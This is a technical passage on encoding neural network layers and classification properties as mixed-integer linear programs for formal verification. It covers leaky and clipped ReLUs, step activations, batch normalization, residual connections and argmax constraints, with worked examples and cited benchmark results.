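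If $\alpha > 1$, the formula $\max(\alpha v, v)$ describes the wrong function. With $\alpha = 2$, the unit outputs $-2$ at $v = -1$, but the maximum of $-2$ and $-1$ is $-1$. The correct formula is $\min(\alpha v, v)$. The identity with $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ still holds, but $1-\alpha$ is now negative, so all four inequalities must change direction:

$$y \le v, \qquad y \le \alpha v,$$

$$y \ge v - (1-\alpha)\,l\,(1-\delta), \qquad y \ge \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,u\,\delta.$$

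A negative $\alpha$ needs no such change, because $\alpha v$ is then the larger of the two whenever $v$ is negative. In every case the largest gap is $|1-\alpha|$ times that of the ReLU. For $l = -2$ and $u = 3$:

| Slope on the negative side | Formula | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (leaky ReLU) | maximum | 1.08, above the graph |
| 0 (ReLU) | maximum | 1.2, above the graph |
| −1 (absolute value) | maximum | 2.4, above the graph |
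| 2 | minimum | 1.2, below the graph |

At $\alpha = 1$ the unit is linear, so there is no gap and no binary variable is needed. A program that reads slopes from a trained network should therefore check each slope before choosing the direction of the inequalities.

Absolute value is the case $\alpha = -1$, with upper limits $y \le v - 2l(1-\delta)$ and $y \le -v + 2u\delta$. Dai and colleagues use these limits for their Lyapunov functions, which contain a sum of absolute values and so need one binary variable for each term that can change sign.

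Verifiers based on linear bounds sometimes use a simpler upper bound on $|v|$. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses a constant, the larger of $-l$ and $u$ (the paper prints $l$ without its minus sign). In the example that constant is 3, whereas the upper edge of the triangle is 2.4 at $v = 0$ and 2 at $v = -2$.

### Clipped ReLU and maxout

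Clipped ReLU limits the output to a cap $c$:

$$y = \max(0, \min(c, v)).$$

It has three pieces: 0, $v$ and $c$. Its graph bends upwards at 0 and downwards at $c$, so the function is not a maximum of affine functions, and binary variables have to switch lower limits as well as upper ones. Without its redundant inequalities, the encoding of Plate and colleagues for $l < 0$ and $u > c$ is

$$y \le c\,\delta_1, \qquad y \le v - l(1-\delta_1),$$

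$$y \ge c\,\delta_2, \qquad y \ge v - (u-c)\,\delta_2, \qquad \delta_1 \ge \delta_2.$$

The output is 0 when both variables are 0, $v$ when $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 0$, and $c$ when both are 1. The last inequality excludes the fourth combination.

For $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $c = 2$, the relaxation allows an output of up to 1 at $v = 0$, compared with 1.2 for a plain ReLU. At $v = 2$, it allows the output to fall to 1.33 instead of 2. No convex relaxation can be tighter at either point. Dai and colleagues build this kind of function from two ReLUs, in this case as $c - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - \mathrm{ReLU}(v))$. Their encoding also uses two binary variables, but its relaxation still allows 1.2 at $v = 0$.

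The cap keeps big-M constants from growing layer by layer, but it reduced solving time only slightly in tests by Plate and colleagues. They used Gurobi to find the smallest output of networks trained to imitate three functions of two variables. With a cap of 2, the distance between the bounds was 0.415 times that of ordinary ReLU networks, and the solving time was 0.931 times as long. With a cap of 5, the figures were 0.560 and 0.974. The extra binary variables seem to have offset most of the gain from the tighter bounds. These were minimization problems with only two inputs, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

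Hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which Antal and colleagues also cover, are shifted and scaled versions of the clipped ReLU, so the same encoding works. A maxout unit can have any number of pieces, but it is a maximum of learned affine functions, so the max-pooling formulations apply, with one binary variable per function.

### Activations that jump

Quantized networks store each activation in a few bits, and binarized networks in one, so their activation functions are step functions. The simplest one outputs $-1$ when $v < 0$ and $1$ when $v \ge 0$. A MILP cannot represent this function exactly, because its constraints describe closed sets, which contain their boundaries, and so cannot express the strict inequality $v < 0$.

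Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, therefore encode the closure of the graph, which allows both values at the jump. For the step above, one binary variable is enough:

$$y = 2\delta - 1, \qquad l(1-\delta) \le v \le u\,\delta.$$

At $v = 0$, $\delta$ can take either value. The encoding includes everything the network can do, so any property proved this way is true of the network. But the solver may return a false counterexample in which some unit is exactly at its jump. Replacing $v < 0$ by $v \le -0.001$ would remove the ambiguity but exclude real inputs, so the solver could miss a real counterexample.

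Jumps also make relaxations looser. The gap of a ReLU shrinks to zero as its bounds approach zero, but the gap of a step does not. Even if $v$ lies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, the relaxation of a step allows every output from $-1$ to $1$ at $v = 0$. Tighter bounds narrow the range of allowed outputs on either side of the jump, but not at the jump itself as long as the bounds allow $v$ to cross it.

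The theory for a maximum does not apply here either, because it defines each piece on the whole box and assumes that the output is at least as large as every piece, which is false for a step function. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette instead restrict each piece to its own slice of the box, between two parallel planes where the weighted sum reaches a breakpoint. This requires two families of inequalities, one for the upper limit and one for the lower, and either family can be exponentially large.

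Anh-Nguyen and Huchette find violated inequalities quickly for staircase functions, such as step functions and the ReLU, in which every piece has slope 0 or the same slope $s$. Finding a cut means solving a linear program. For a staircase, after rescaling, every coordinate of every corner of the feasible region is $-1$, 0 or 1. A special-purpose algorithm can exploit this, with a running time that grows like $n \log n + \max(k, n)$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ pieces, whereas a single simplex step can take on the order of $n^2k^2$ operations. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette report that the cuts shorten exact verification of quantized networks, and they use the staircase method as a building block for arbitrary piecewise-linear activations. Leaky ReLU is not a staircase because its slopes are $\alpha$ and 1, but subtracting $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the activation's input, makes it one with slopes 0 and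 $1 - \alpha$.

### Verification times

A fair comparison of leaky ReLU with ReLU would require training the same architecture with each activation and timing the same verifier on both networks. No such comparison appears to have been published. Anderson and colleagues proved their leaky ReLU results but did not run timing experiments on them.

Shmuel and Katz give query times for three leaky ReLU networks that classify MNIST digits, but none for ReLU versions. They used Marabou, which is not a MILP solver, and tested whether it ran better with extra bounds that link two or three selected units. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, and the mean times cover only the solved queries.

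| Hidden layers | Queries | Marabou alone | With the extra bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 units | 100 | 97 solved, 129 s | 100 solved, 67 s |
| 8 of 100 units | 100 | 33 solved, 501 s | 98 solved, 294 s |
| 14 of 28 units | 36 | 26 solved, 16 s | 29 solved, 1,321 s |

Three additional hard queries could account for the increase from 16 to 1,321 seconds. With Marabou alone, the network with eight layers was much harder than the one with five, although both use the same activation. Comparing a leaky ReLU network with a ReLU network of a different depth would therefore reveal little about the activation.

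## Batch normalization and residual connections

Pooling and activation layers need binary variables because they have more than one linear piece. Batch normalization and residual connections, which most modern image classifiers contain, are affine after training, so they add none. They can still make a network harder to verify because they affect the size of the coefficients and the tightness of the bounds.

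### Batch normalization after training

Training usually processes examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the batch mean from the weighted sum $v$ and divides by the batch standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. During training the layer is not affine, because the mean and standard deviation depend on the examples in the batch.

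The training software also keeps running averages of the mean and the variance. After training these averages stay fixed at $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the size of a perturbation. Everything except $v$ is now a known number, so batch normalization is the affine function $\mathrm{BN}(v) = sv + (\beta - s\mu)$, where $s = \gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$.

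If $v = w \cdot x + b$ comes from a linear layer, we can fold the normalization into that layer by changing its weights and bias:

$$w' = s\,w, \qquad b' = s\,(b-\mu) + \beta.$$

For example, suppose a unit has one input, $w = 3$ and $b = -1$, and is followed by a normalization with $\gamma = 2$, $\mu = 1$, $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $s = 1$, so $w' = 3$ and $b' = (-1-1) + 0.5 = -1.5$. At $x = 1$, the original unit computes $v = 2$, normalizes it to 0.5, doubles that to 1 and adds 0.5 to get 1.5. The folded unit gives the same output, $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$.

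In a convolutional layer, each output channel has its own $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Folding multiplies a channel's whole filter by one number, so the result is still a convolution.

When the scale $\gamma$ is negative, the upper and lower bounds swap. With $\gamma = -2$ in the example, $\mathrm{BN}(v) = -v + 1.5$, which maps the range $[-2, 3]$ to $[-1.5, 3.5]$, with the lower end coming from $v = 3$. A program that folds before computing bounds handles this automatically.

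If a step function follows batch normalization, as in a binarized network, the normalization only moves the step's threshold. For positive $s$, the output is 1 exactly when $v \ge \mu - \beta/s$, and for negative $s$ the inequality reverses. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a traffic-sign classifier of this kind with 1,772,896 binary parameters and only 2,368 real-valued ones, which come from batch normalization. When a layer's inputs and weights are all $-1$ or $1$ and it has no fractional bias, $v$ is an integer. For positive $s$, we can then round the threshold up to an integer $k$ and encode the two cases as $v \ge k$ and $v \le k-1$. This removes the ambiguity at the threshold without excluding any valid input.

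### When the previous layer cannot absorb it

Folding batch normalization into the previous layer requires that layer to be linear and nothing else in the network to use its output $v$. Pre-activation residual networks break both conditions. Each block starts with a normalization that follows an addition, and a shortcut carries the unnormalized $v$ past the block, so rescaling the weights that produce $v$ would also change the value on the shortcut.

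In such cases the program keeps $v$ and adds the equation

$$y = s\,v + (\beta - s\mu).$$

This adds one continuous variable and one equation per unit, and a modeller can avoid both by substituting the right-hand side wherever $y$ appears.

If the normalization follows a ReLU, the next linear layer can often absorb it instead. Let $h$ be the vector of ReLU outputs, $S$ the diagonal matrix of scales and $t$ the vector of constants $\beta - s\mu$. A next layer with weights $W$ and bias $c$ then computes

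$$W(Sh + t) + c = (WS)\,h + (Wt + c).$$

When a convolution with zero padding follows batch normalization, each padded position contributes 0 rather than $t$. For a one-dimensional filter with three weights of 1 and $t = 0.5$, the extra constant is therefore 1.5 in the interior but only 1 at the edge. A convolutional layer cannot represent this difference because it has one bias per channel, but a MILP can because it has a separate equation for each position.

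Transformers usually have layer normalization, which computes the mean and the standard deviation from the current input, even after training. It therefore never becomes affine, and a MILP cannot encode it exactly. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which Kaulen and colleagues also describe, replaces it with batch normalization to make the networks easier to verify. (The softmax in those networks is still not piecewise linear.)

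### Very small variances

A unit that hardly varied on the training data has a $\sigma^2$ close to 0. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common default, the denominator is about 0.0032. In the example unit, this raises $s$ from 1 to about 632, $w'$ to about 1,897 and $b'$ to about $-1{,}264$. Another unit with the same weight but a standard deviation of 100 has a folded weight of 0.06, which is smaller by a factor of more than 30,000.

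Solvers satisfy constraints only to within a small tolerance, and an error of $10^{-6}$ in $v$ becomes an error of about 0.0006 after such a normalization. The normalization can also widen the bounds, because $v$ hardly varied over the training data but may vary more over the region to verify. If it changes by 0.1, the normalized value changes by 63, and the big-M constants of the next ReLU have to cover that range.

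Folding often helps with this, because a small variance commonly comes from tiny incoming weights, which partly cancel the large scale when the two are multiplied. With $w = 0.003$ and a scale of 632, a separate equation would put both numbers into the program, whereas the folded weight is about 1.9.

If a ReLU unit's folded weights are still large, we can divide its incoming weights and bias by a constant $c > 0$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $c$. This does not change the network's output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cv) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for any positive $c$. However, it moves the large factor to the next layer, so it helps only if the outgoing weights are small.

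Tjeng and colleagues give indirect evidence that the range of coefficients matters. In their MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, many weights were close to zero. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The mean time per image fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They suggest that the program was faster to solve because it was smaller and had fewer numerical problems, but their experiment does not show how much each contributed.

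### Shortcuts are linear

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

$$z = x + F(x).$$

The block $F$ typically consists of two or three convolutions with normalizations and ReLUs between them. The ReLUs need binary variables as usual, but the addition is one linear equation per coordinate, $z_i = x_i + F_i(x)$, with no binary variable or big-M constant.

The addition requires $x$ and $F(x)$ to have the same shape. Where a block changes the shape, for example from 64 channels on a 16×16 grid to 128 channels on an 8×8 grid, the shortcut applies a matrix $P$, usually a convolution with a 1×1 filter:

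$$z = Px + F(x).$$

This projection shortcut is linear as well, and if it has its own batch normalization, we fold that into $P$.

Some networks, such as DenseNets, concatenate $x$ and $F(x)$ instead of adding them, which involves no arithmetic. If the next layer has weights $A$ for $x$ and $B$ for $F(x)$, it computes $Ax + BF(x)$ plus a bias. Residual addition is the special case where $A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix.

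A shortcut that multiplies its two branches, like the gates in some older architectures, has no exact MILP encoding because a product of two variables is not piecewise linear.

Shortcuts can also help to state a property. One benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues checks that the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. The competition's file format could not express a condition involving both inputs and outputs, so the benchmark's designers added a shortcut that copies the inputs to the output layer. A MILP does not need this shortcut because the network's inputs are already variables.

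### Lost correlation between the branches

A shortcut's indirect drawback is that the computed bounds can be loose. Interval arithmetic bounds a sum by adding the bounds of its terms, as if the terms could vary independently, but both terms in a residual block depend on $x$.

Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and let $F(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Then $F(x)$ lies between $-1$ and 0, and interval arithmetic gives

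$$z \in [-1, 1] + [-1, 0] = [-2, 1].$$

The value $-2$ would require $x = -1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 1$ at the same time, which is impossible. Because $z$ equals $x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, its range is $[-1, 0]$.

The LP relaxation gives this range because both branches use the same variable $x$. Let $h$ be the output of the ReLU. Since $h \ge x$, we have $z = x - h \le 0$. The upper edge of the triangle gives $h \le \tfrac12(x+1)$, so $z \ge \tfrac12(x-1) \ge -1$.

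A ReLU that follows the addition is unstable with the bounds $[-2, 1]$ and needs a binary variable. With the bounds $[-1, 0]$, it is stable and always outputs 0.

Other methods fall between these two, keeping part of the correlation with less computation than a linear program. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of error terms between $-1$ and 1, and different values can share error terms. Here $x = e_1$, and the usual zonotope for the ReLU is $h = 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$. Subtracting $h$ from $x$ partly cancels the shared term $e_1$ and gives $z = -0.25 + 0.5e_1 - 0.25e_2$, which lies between $-1$ and 0.5.

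Verifiers that substitute linear bounds backwards through the network add the coefficients of $x$ from both branches before they insert the range of $x$. For the upper bound on $z$ they need a lower bound on the ReLU, which can be $h \ge \alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This gives $z \le (1-\alpha)x \le 1-\alpha$, so whether they can show that the next ReLU is stable depends on $\alpha$.

| Method | Range of $z$ | Next ReLU |
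|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $[-2, 1]$ | unstable |
| Linear bounds with $\alpha = 0$ | $[-1, 1]$ | unstable |
| Zonotope | $[-1, 0.5]$ | unstable |
| Linear bounds with $\alpha = 1$ | $[-1, 0]$ | stable |
| LP relaxation | $[-1, 0]$ | stable |

Interval arithmetic loses more precision as depth grows. If we chain eight copies of this block, it reduces the lower bound by 1 per block and ends with the range $[-9, 1]$. It also treats the ReLU in every block as unstable, so the program needs eight binary variables. With bounds from the LP relaxation, only the first block needs a binary variable, and the range stays at $[-1, 0]$.

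Real networks can behave far worse than this. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) warn that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network, the error of naive bounds can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow. They trained networks to keep zonotope-based bounds tight. Special layers add shared error terms where precision matters and remove them where speed matters, without changing the network's ordinary output. They used this method to train a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-100, and proved them robust on some images. Their verification is incomplete, so the other images remain undecided.

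Interval bounds can be loose even when the ReLUs are stable. If $x$ lies between 0.5 and 1, the ReLU in the example is always active and $z$ is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic still gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$. When every ReLU in a block is stable, it is therefore worth multiplying out the block's weights and adding the shortcut before computing bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues describe a general way to trade accuracy against time. To bound a value, they choose some earlier values that already have bounds, treat them as independent, and discard everything before them. Interval arithmetic is the case where the chosen values are those immediately before the one being bounded, which for $z$ are $x$ and $F(x)$. Choosing only the block's input $x$ retains the constraints inside the block, and in the example the resulting small linear program already gives $[-1, 0]$.

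Even the LP relaxation is not always exact, since it relaxes each ReLU separately. With $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $z$ is always 0, but the LP relaxation gives bounds of $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and interval arithmetic gives $[-2, 2]$.

### Rewriting a residual network as a plain one

If a verifier accepts only a plain chain of linear layers and ReLUs, we have to carry $x$ through the block's hidden layers, as we did with $b$ in the formula for pairwise maxima.

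Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, use the version that needs no bounds:

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first hidden layer computes both terms alongside the units of $F$. Later hidden layers copy them unchanged, because applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. The last layer subtracts the second term from the first and adds the difference to $F(x)$. (The weight matrices in the paper have a minus sign in the middle layers that would set the second copy to 0. Both copies need the identity matrix there.)

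If $x$ has $m$ coordinates, this adds $2m$ ReLUs to each hidden layer. For 16 channels on a 32×32 grid, $m$ is 16,384, so every hidden layer in the block gains 32,768 ReLUs. Those in the first hidden layer are unstable wherever $x$ can change sign. Those in later layers receive only nonnegative inputs, so they are stable and need no binary variables.

The rewrite also loosens the relaxation. In the running example it turns $z$ into

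$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - h.$$

The relaxation now treats three ReLUs separately, and at $x = 0$ it allows the first to be 0.5 while the other two are 0. The range of $z$ widens from $[-1, 0]$ to $[-1, 0.5]$, and the next ReLU becomes unstable again. A tool could detect that $h$ is the same unit as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and merge them, but the units in a real block compute different sums, so this merge is not available.

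Shifting $x$ by a proven lower bound, as for pairwise maxima, avoids most of this overhead. The shift takes one stable ReLU per coordinate and leaves the relaxation as tight as before. The original residual design does not need it, because a ReLU follows each addition and the next block's input is therefore already nonnegative. In pre-activation networks, the shortcut also carries negative values, so the shift is necessary.

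Cui and colleagues needed the rewrite to check whether a network is invertible. They encode two copies of the network in one MILP and search for two different inputs with the same output. In their tests on small residual networks with a single hidden layer, the input dimension affected the running time more than the number of hidden units did. This may be because the rewrite and their measure of the distance between two inputs both require binary variables in proportion to the input dimension.

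Benchmark designers make similar conversions. Kaulen and colleagues include a set of "two-level lattice" networks, which naturally have several parallel paths. Because many tools accept only fully connected networks, the published files stack the paths into one wide network in which most weights are zero. A MILP built from such a file can skip the zeros, so stacking adds little to its size. Identity paths add more because they introduce extra ReLUs.

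### The 2019 residual network result

In the 2019 version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual network of 107,496 units that classifies CIFAR-10 images. It has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. Each colour value could change by up to 8/255. Verification took 15 seconds per image on average, and the solver reached the time limit of 1,200 seconds on 0.31% of the images.

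The network came from earlier work on training for verifiability. That training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from the dual of a linear program, so it directly favors networks with tight linear relaxations. On average only 1,906 units were unstable, and 89% of all units were always active, which makes the network nearly linear around each image. The bounds ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes. For at least half of the images the solver did not have to branch, and for 95% it explored at most three nodes of the search tree.

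Gaining this robustness greatly reduced the network's accuracy. It misclassified 72.93% of the test images even when they were unchanged, so there was no robustness to prove for those images. The solver failed to reach a decision for about 1.1% of the images that the network classified correctly.

An earlier incomplete method had certified 21.48% of the images, and a gradient attack had found misclassified variants for 76.52%. The exact MILP method raised these figures to 22.40% and 77.29%, so it mostly resolved images that the less computationally demanding methods had left undecided.

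A comparison with a plain CIFAR-10 network in the same paper suggests that the shortcuts themselves did little to slow verification. The plain network had 6,244 units, 371 of them unstable, and was tested against changes of up to 2/255. Verifying it took 22 seconds per image, longer than for the residual network, which had five times as many unstable units. The two networks differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled test, but the result fits the view that training mattered more than architecture.

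### Residual networks in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition for neural network verifiers now has two benchmarks with residual image classifiers, and both use batch normalization. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these details:

| Data set | Classes | Layers | Parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
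| CIFAR-100, medium | 100 | 17 convolutional, 2 linear | 2.5 million | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 100 | 19 convolutional, 2 linear | 3.8 million | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 17 convolutional, 2 linear | 3.6 million | 200 |

Each network has eight residual blocks, and the large CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18. A verifier has 100 seconds per image, a twelfth of the limit in the 2019 test, but it can use a GPU. The designers removed images that basic linear bounds can certify, so the remaining ones are harder than a random sample. They also used those bounds in training, which made these networks, like the one from 2019, easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

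Ten of the 13 tools entered both benchmarks in 2026, compared with five of seven in 2025. Support for residual connections is therefore common, though not universal. The developers of nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, added some support for them in 2026 but did not enter these two benchmarks. A tool that enters a benchmark may still fail to solve it. SuperSimple, one of the ten, only runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching.

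α,β-CROWN won in both years. It computes linear bounds on a GPU, optimizes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, and branches when the bounds are too loose. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses a mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks.

Shortcuts can also make it easier to train a network that can be proved correct. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks to find the nonzero entries of a vector with up to 50 coordinates, using fewer measurements than coordinates. An automated verifier then proved that the networks give the right answer for every valid vector, a much stronger guarantee than robustness around one image. Every hidden layer had a shortcut from the first layer, and these shortcuts were critical to getting a correct network in all but the easiest settings.

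## Argmax, ties and the negation of a classification property

The layer encodings determine the network's logits. To complete the program, we add constraints for the negation of the property being verified, which for a classifier usually concerns which logit is highest. The argmax is the position of the highest logit, and the maximum is its value. For the logits 2, 5 and 3, the argmax is class 2 and the maximum is 5. Adding 10 to all three raises the maximum to 15 but does not change the argmax.

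A max-pooling unit outputs the maximum of its inputs, so its encoding has to compute that value. Most classification properties don't use the value, so some of them are much simpler to encode than a maximum.

### From "and" to "or"

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the logits. Class $c$ wins if

$$y_c > y_k \quad \text{for every } k \ne c.$$

Leaving ties aside for now, class $c$ wins when $n-1$ linear inequalities all hold, so we can require it to win without any binary variable.

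A verifier looks for a counterexample, so it needs the negation. De Morgan's laws give it: the negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B", and the negation of "A or B" is "not A, and not B". Class $c$ therefore fails to win if

$$y_k \ge y_c \quad \text{for some } k \ne c,$$

which is an "or" of $n-1$ inequalities. In terms of the margins $y_k - y_c$, class $c$ wins when all of them are negative and fails when at least one is not.

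Linear constraints alone cannot express this "or", because they describe a convex region. Suppose $y_c = 0$ and there are two wrong classes. Class $c$ loses when their logits are $(1, -3)$ or $(-3, 1)$, but it wins at the midpoint, $(-1, -1)$. The encoding therefore needs binary variables for the alternatives, or a separate program for each.

If the property is itself an "or", its negation is an "and", and the difficulty disappears. An example is a targeted error. The property "the network never predicts class $t$" holds if, at every input, some other class scores higher than $t$. Its negation is

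$$y_t \ge y_k \quad \text{for every } k \ne t,$$

which takes $n-1$ inequalities, one program and no binary variables for the property.

Targeted and untargeted searches are easy to confuse because an untargeted search also tries one wrong class at a time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) finds an image's exact robustness radius by solving one MILP per wrong class $k$, each minimizing the perturbation subject only to $y_k \ge y_c$. A solution with $y_c = 2$, $y_k = 3$ and a third logit of 5 satisfies that constraint, although the network predicts the third class. The solution counts in an untargeted search because the image is misclassified, but it doesn't show that the network can predict $k$.

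### Allowed and forbidden classes

Many properties divide the classes into an allowed set $A$ and a forbidden set $B$. The prediction is allowed if the highest logit in $A$ exceeds every logit in $B$. The negation is

$$\text{for some } b \in B: \quad y_b \ge y_a \ \text{ for every } a \in A.$$

We don't have to compare $b$ with the other forbidden classes, because the property also fails if one of them scores higher. So the negation has one alternative per forbidden class, and each alternative has one inequality per allowed class.

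The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have properties of several such shapes. Each network scores five advisories: Clear-of-Conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. These four examples are from MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, and each applies to its own region of inputs:

| Property | Alternatives in the negation | Inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|
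| Must advise Strong Right | 4 | 1 |
| Must advise Clear-of-Conflict or Weak Left | 3 | 2 |
| Must not advise Strong Left or Strong Right | 2 | 3 |
| Must not advise Clear-of-Conflict | 1 | 4 |

The last property applies when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. MathWorks used bounds and input splitting instead of a MILP to prove it for 42 of the 45 networks and find violations in the other three.

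In the original version of these networks, the predicted class is the one with the lowest score. MathWorks multiplies the last layer by $-1$ so that the highest score determines the prediction instead. This reverses every inequality between scores, so an inequality copied unchanged from one version to the other will be wrong.

### Top-k robustness

With many similar classes, a user may accept a prediction as long as the correct class $c$ stays among the $k$ highest. This top-$k$ property fails if at least $k$ wrong classes score as high as $c$ or higher. Written out, the negation is an "or" over every set $S$ of $k$ wrong classes:

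$$\bigvee_{|S| = k} \ \bigwedge_{j \in S} \ (y_j \ge y_c).$$

With 10 classes and $k = 3$ there are 84 such sets. With 1,000 classes and $k = 5$ there are more than 8 trillion. We can avoid listing them by counting, with one binary variable $z_j$ per wrong class:

$$y_j \ge y_c - M_j(1 - z_j), \qquad \sum_{j \ne c} z_j \ge k, \qquad M_j = u_c - l_j.$$

Setting $z_j = 1$ forces class $j$ to score at least as high as $c$, and the sum constraint requires $k$ such classes. Conversely, if $k$ classes score that high, setting their variables to 1 and the others to 0 satisfies all the constraints. The encoding uses $n-1$ binary variables and $n$ inequalities for any $k$.

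"Top-$k$ robustness" can also mean that the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes never changes. This property is a conjunction, since every class in the set must outscore every class outside it. Its negation is a disjunction of $k(n-k)$ inequalities, which is 21 inequalities for $n = 10$ and $k = 3$. For $k = 1$, the two meanings are the same.

### When the winner is not known in advance

In all these cases, the property specifies which classes to compare. Sometimes, however, a later part of the program depends on which class has the largest logit, so the argmax itself has to be a variable. This free argmax needs one selector variable $z_i$ per class, with $z_1 + \dots + z_n = 1$. There are two common ways to link the selectors to the logits.

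The pairwise encoding compares every class with every other:

$$y_i \ge y_j - M_{ij}(1 - z_i) \quad \text{for all } i \ne j, \qquad M_{ij} = u_j - l_i.$$

If $z_i = 1$, these constraints make $y_i$ at least as large as every other logit. The constraints for each other class $k$ are then redundant, because no logit $y_j$ exceeds $y_k$ by more than $M_{kj}$.

The other encoding introduces a variable $t$ for the maximum:

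$$y_i \le t \le y_i + M_i(1 - z_i) \quad \text{for all } i.$$

This is the max-pooling encoding with the same constants. Here we want the binary variables, which we used there only to compute the output $t$.

| | Pairwise | Shared maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Binary variables | $n$ | $n$ |
| Continuous variables | 0 | 1 |
| Inequalities | $n(n-1)$ | $2n$ |
| Inequalities for 10 classes | 90 | 20 |
| Inequalities for 1,000 classes | 999,000 | 2,000 |

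The extra inequalities can make the relaxation tighter. Eliminating $t$ from the second encoding leaves $y_j \le y_i + M_i(1-z_i)$ for every pair, which is the pairwise encoding with the single constant $M_i$ in place of the separate $M_{ij}$. Suppose three logits have the bounds $[0,4]$, $[1,3]$ and $[2,5]$ and the values 0, 3 and 2, so class 1 doesn't win. The pairwise encoding has $M_{12} = 3$, and $0 \ge 3 - 3(1-z_1)$ forces $z_1$ to be 0. The shared maximum has $M_1 = 5$, and its relaxation allows $z_1$ to be as large as 0.4. The pairwise form is practical for a handful of classes but probably not for a thousand.

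*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a third option, a MILP encoding with Boolean variables for the order of each pair of outputs. The number of binary variables therefore also grows like $n^2$, but the encoding represents the complete ranking, which is more than is needed for an argmax.

### Where a free argmax arises

A program may need to encode the argmax when a controller takes the best-scored action. If action $i$ turns the aircraft at rate $r_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, then the chosen rate is $\sum_i z_i r_i$, and the constraints for the next position can use it. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so a check over two time steps has to use the first argmax to select the second network. The benchmark properties cover a single step, so they don't need this encoding.

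Another is a pair of networks that must agree, such as a network and its compressed version. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls two networks top-1 equivalent if they predict the same class for every input in a region, and describes an earlier tool, MILPEquiv, that puts both networks and the property into one MILP. With selectors $z_i$ for one network and $z_i'$ for the other, we can express disagreement as

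$$z_i + z_i' \le 1 \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, write the same constraint in logical form: "if $i$ wins in the first run, it doesn't win in the second". They compare two runs of one network on people who differ only in an attribute such as ethnicity. Their networks consist of Boolean gates, so a solver for Boolean formulas can replace the MILP solver. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) encodes disagreement between two networks for an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic.

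*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. The problem is already hard for networks with two outputs, which means that the difficulty comes from the networks themselves and a better encoding of the argmax would not remove it.

Decision models are another source. In two-stage robust optimization, a planner makes some decisions before learning uncertain data and others afterwards, aiming to minimize the worst-case cost. For example, a company chooses where to open warehouses before it knows demand, then assigns customers to them. In *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization*, Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the second-stage cost of a decision under a given demand scenario, and embed the network in a MILP that chooses the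 decision.

The initial formulation minimizes the highest predicted cost, which requires only the maximum, but any prediction error directly affects the objective. The improved formulation uses the network only to select the worst scenario from a list, through a shared maximum and one selector per scenario, and computes that scenario's cost exactly. Errors in the predicted costs don't matter as long as the worst scenario still has the highest predicted cost.

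### Softmax and confidence

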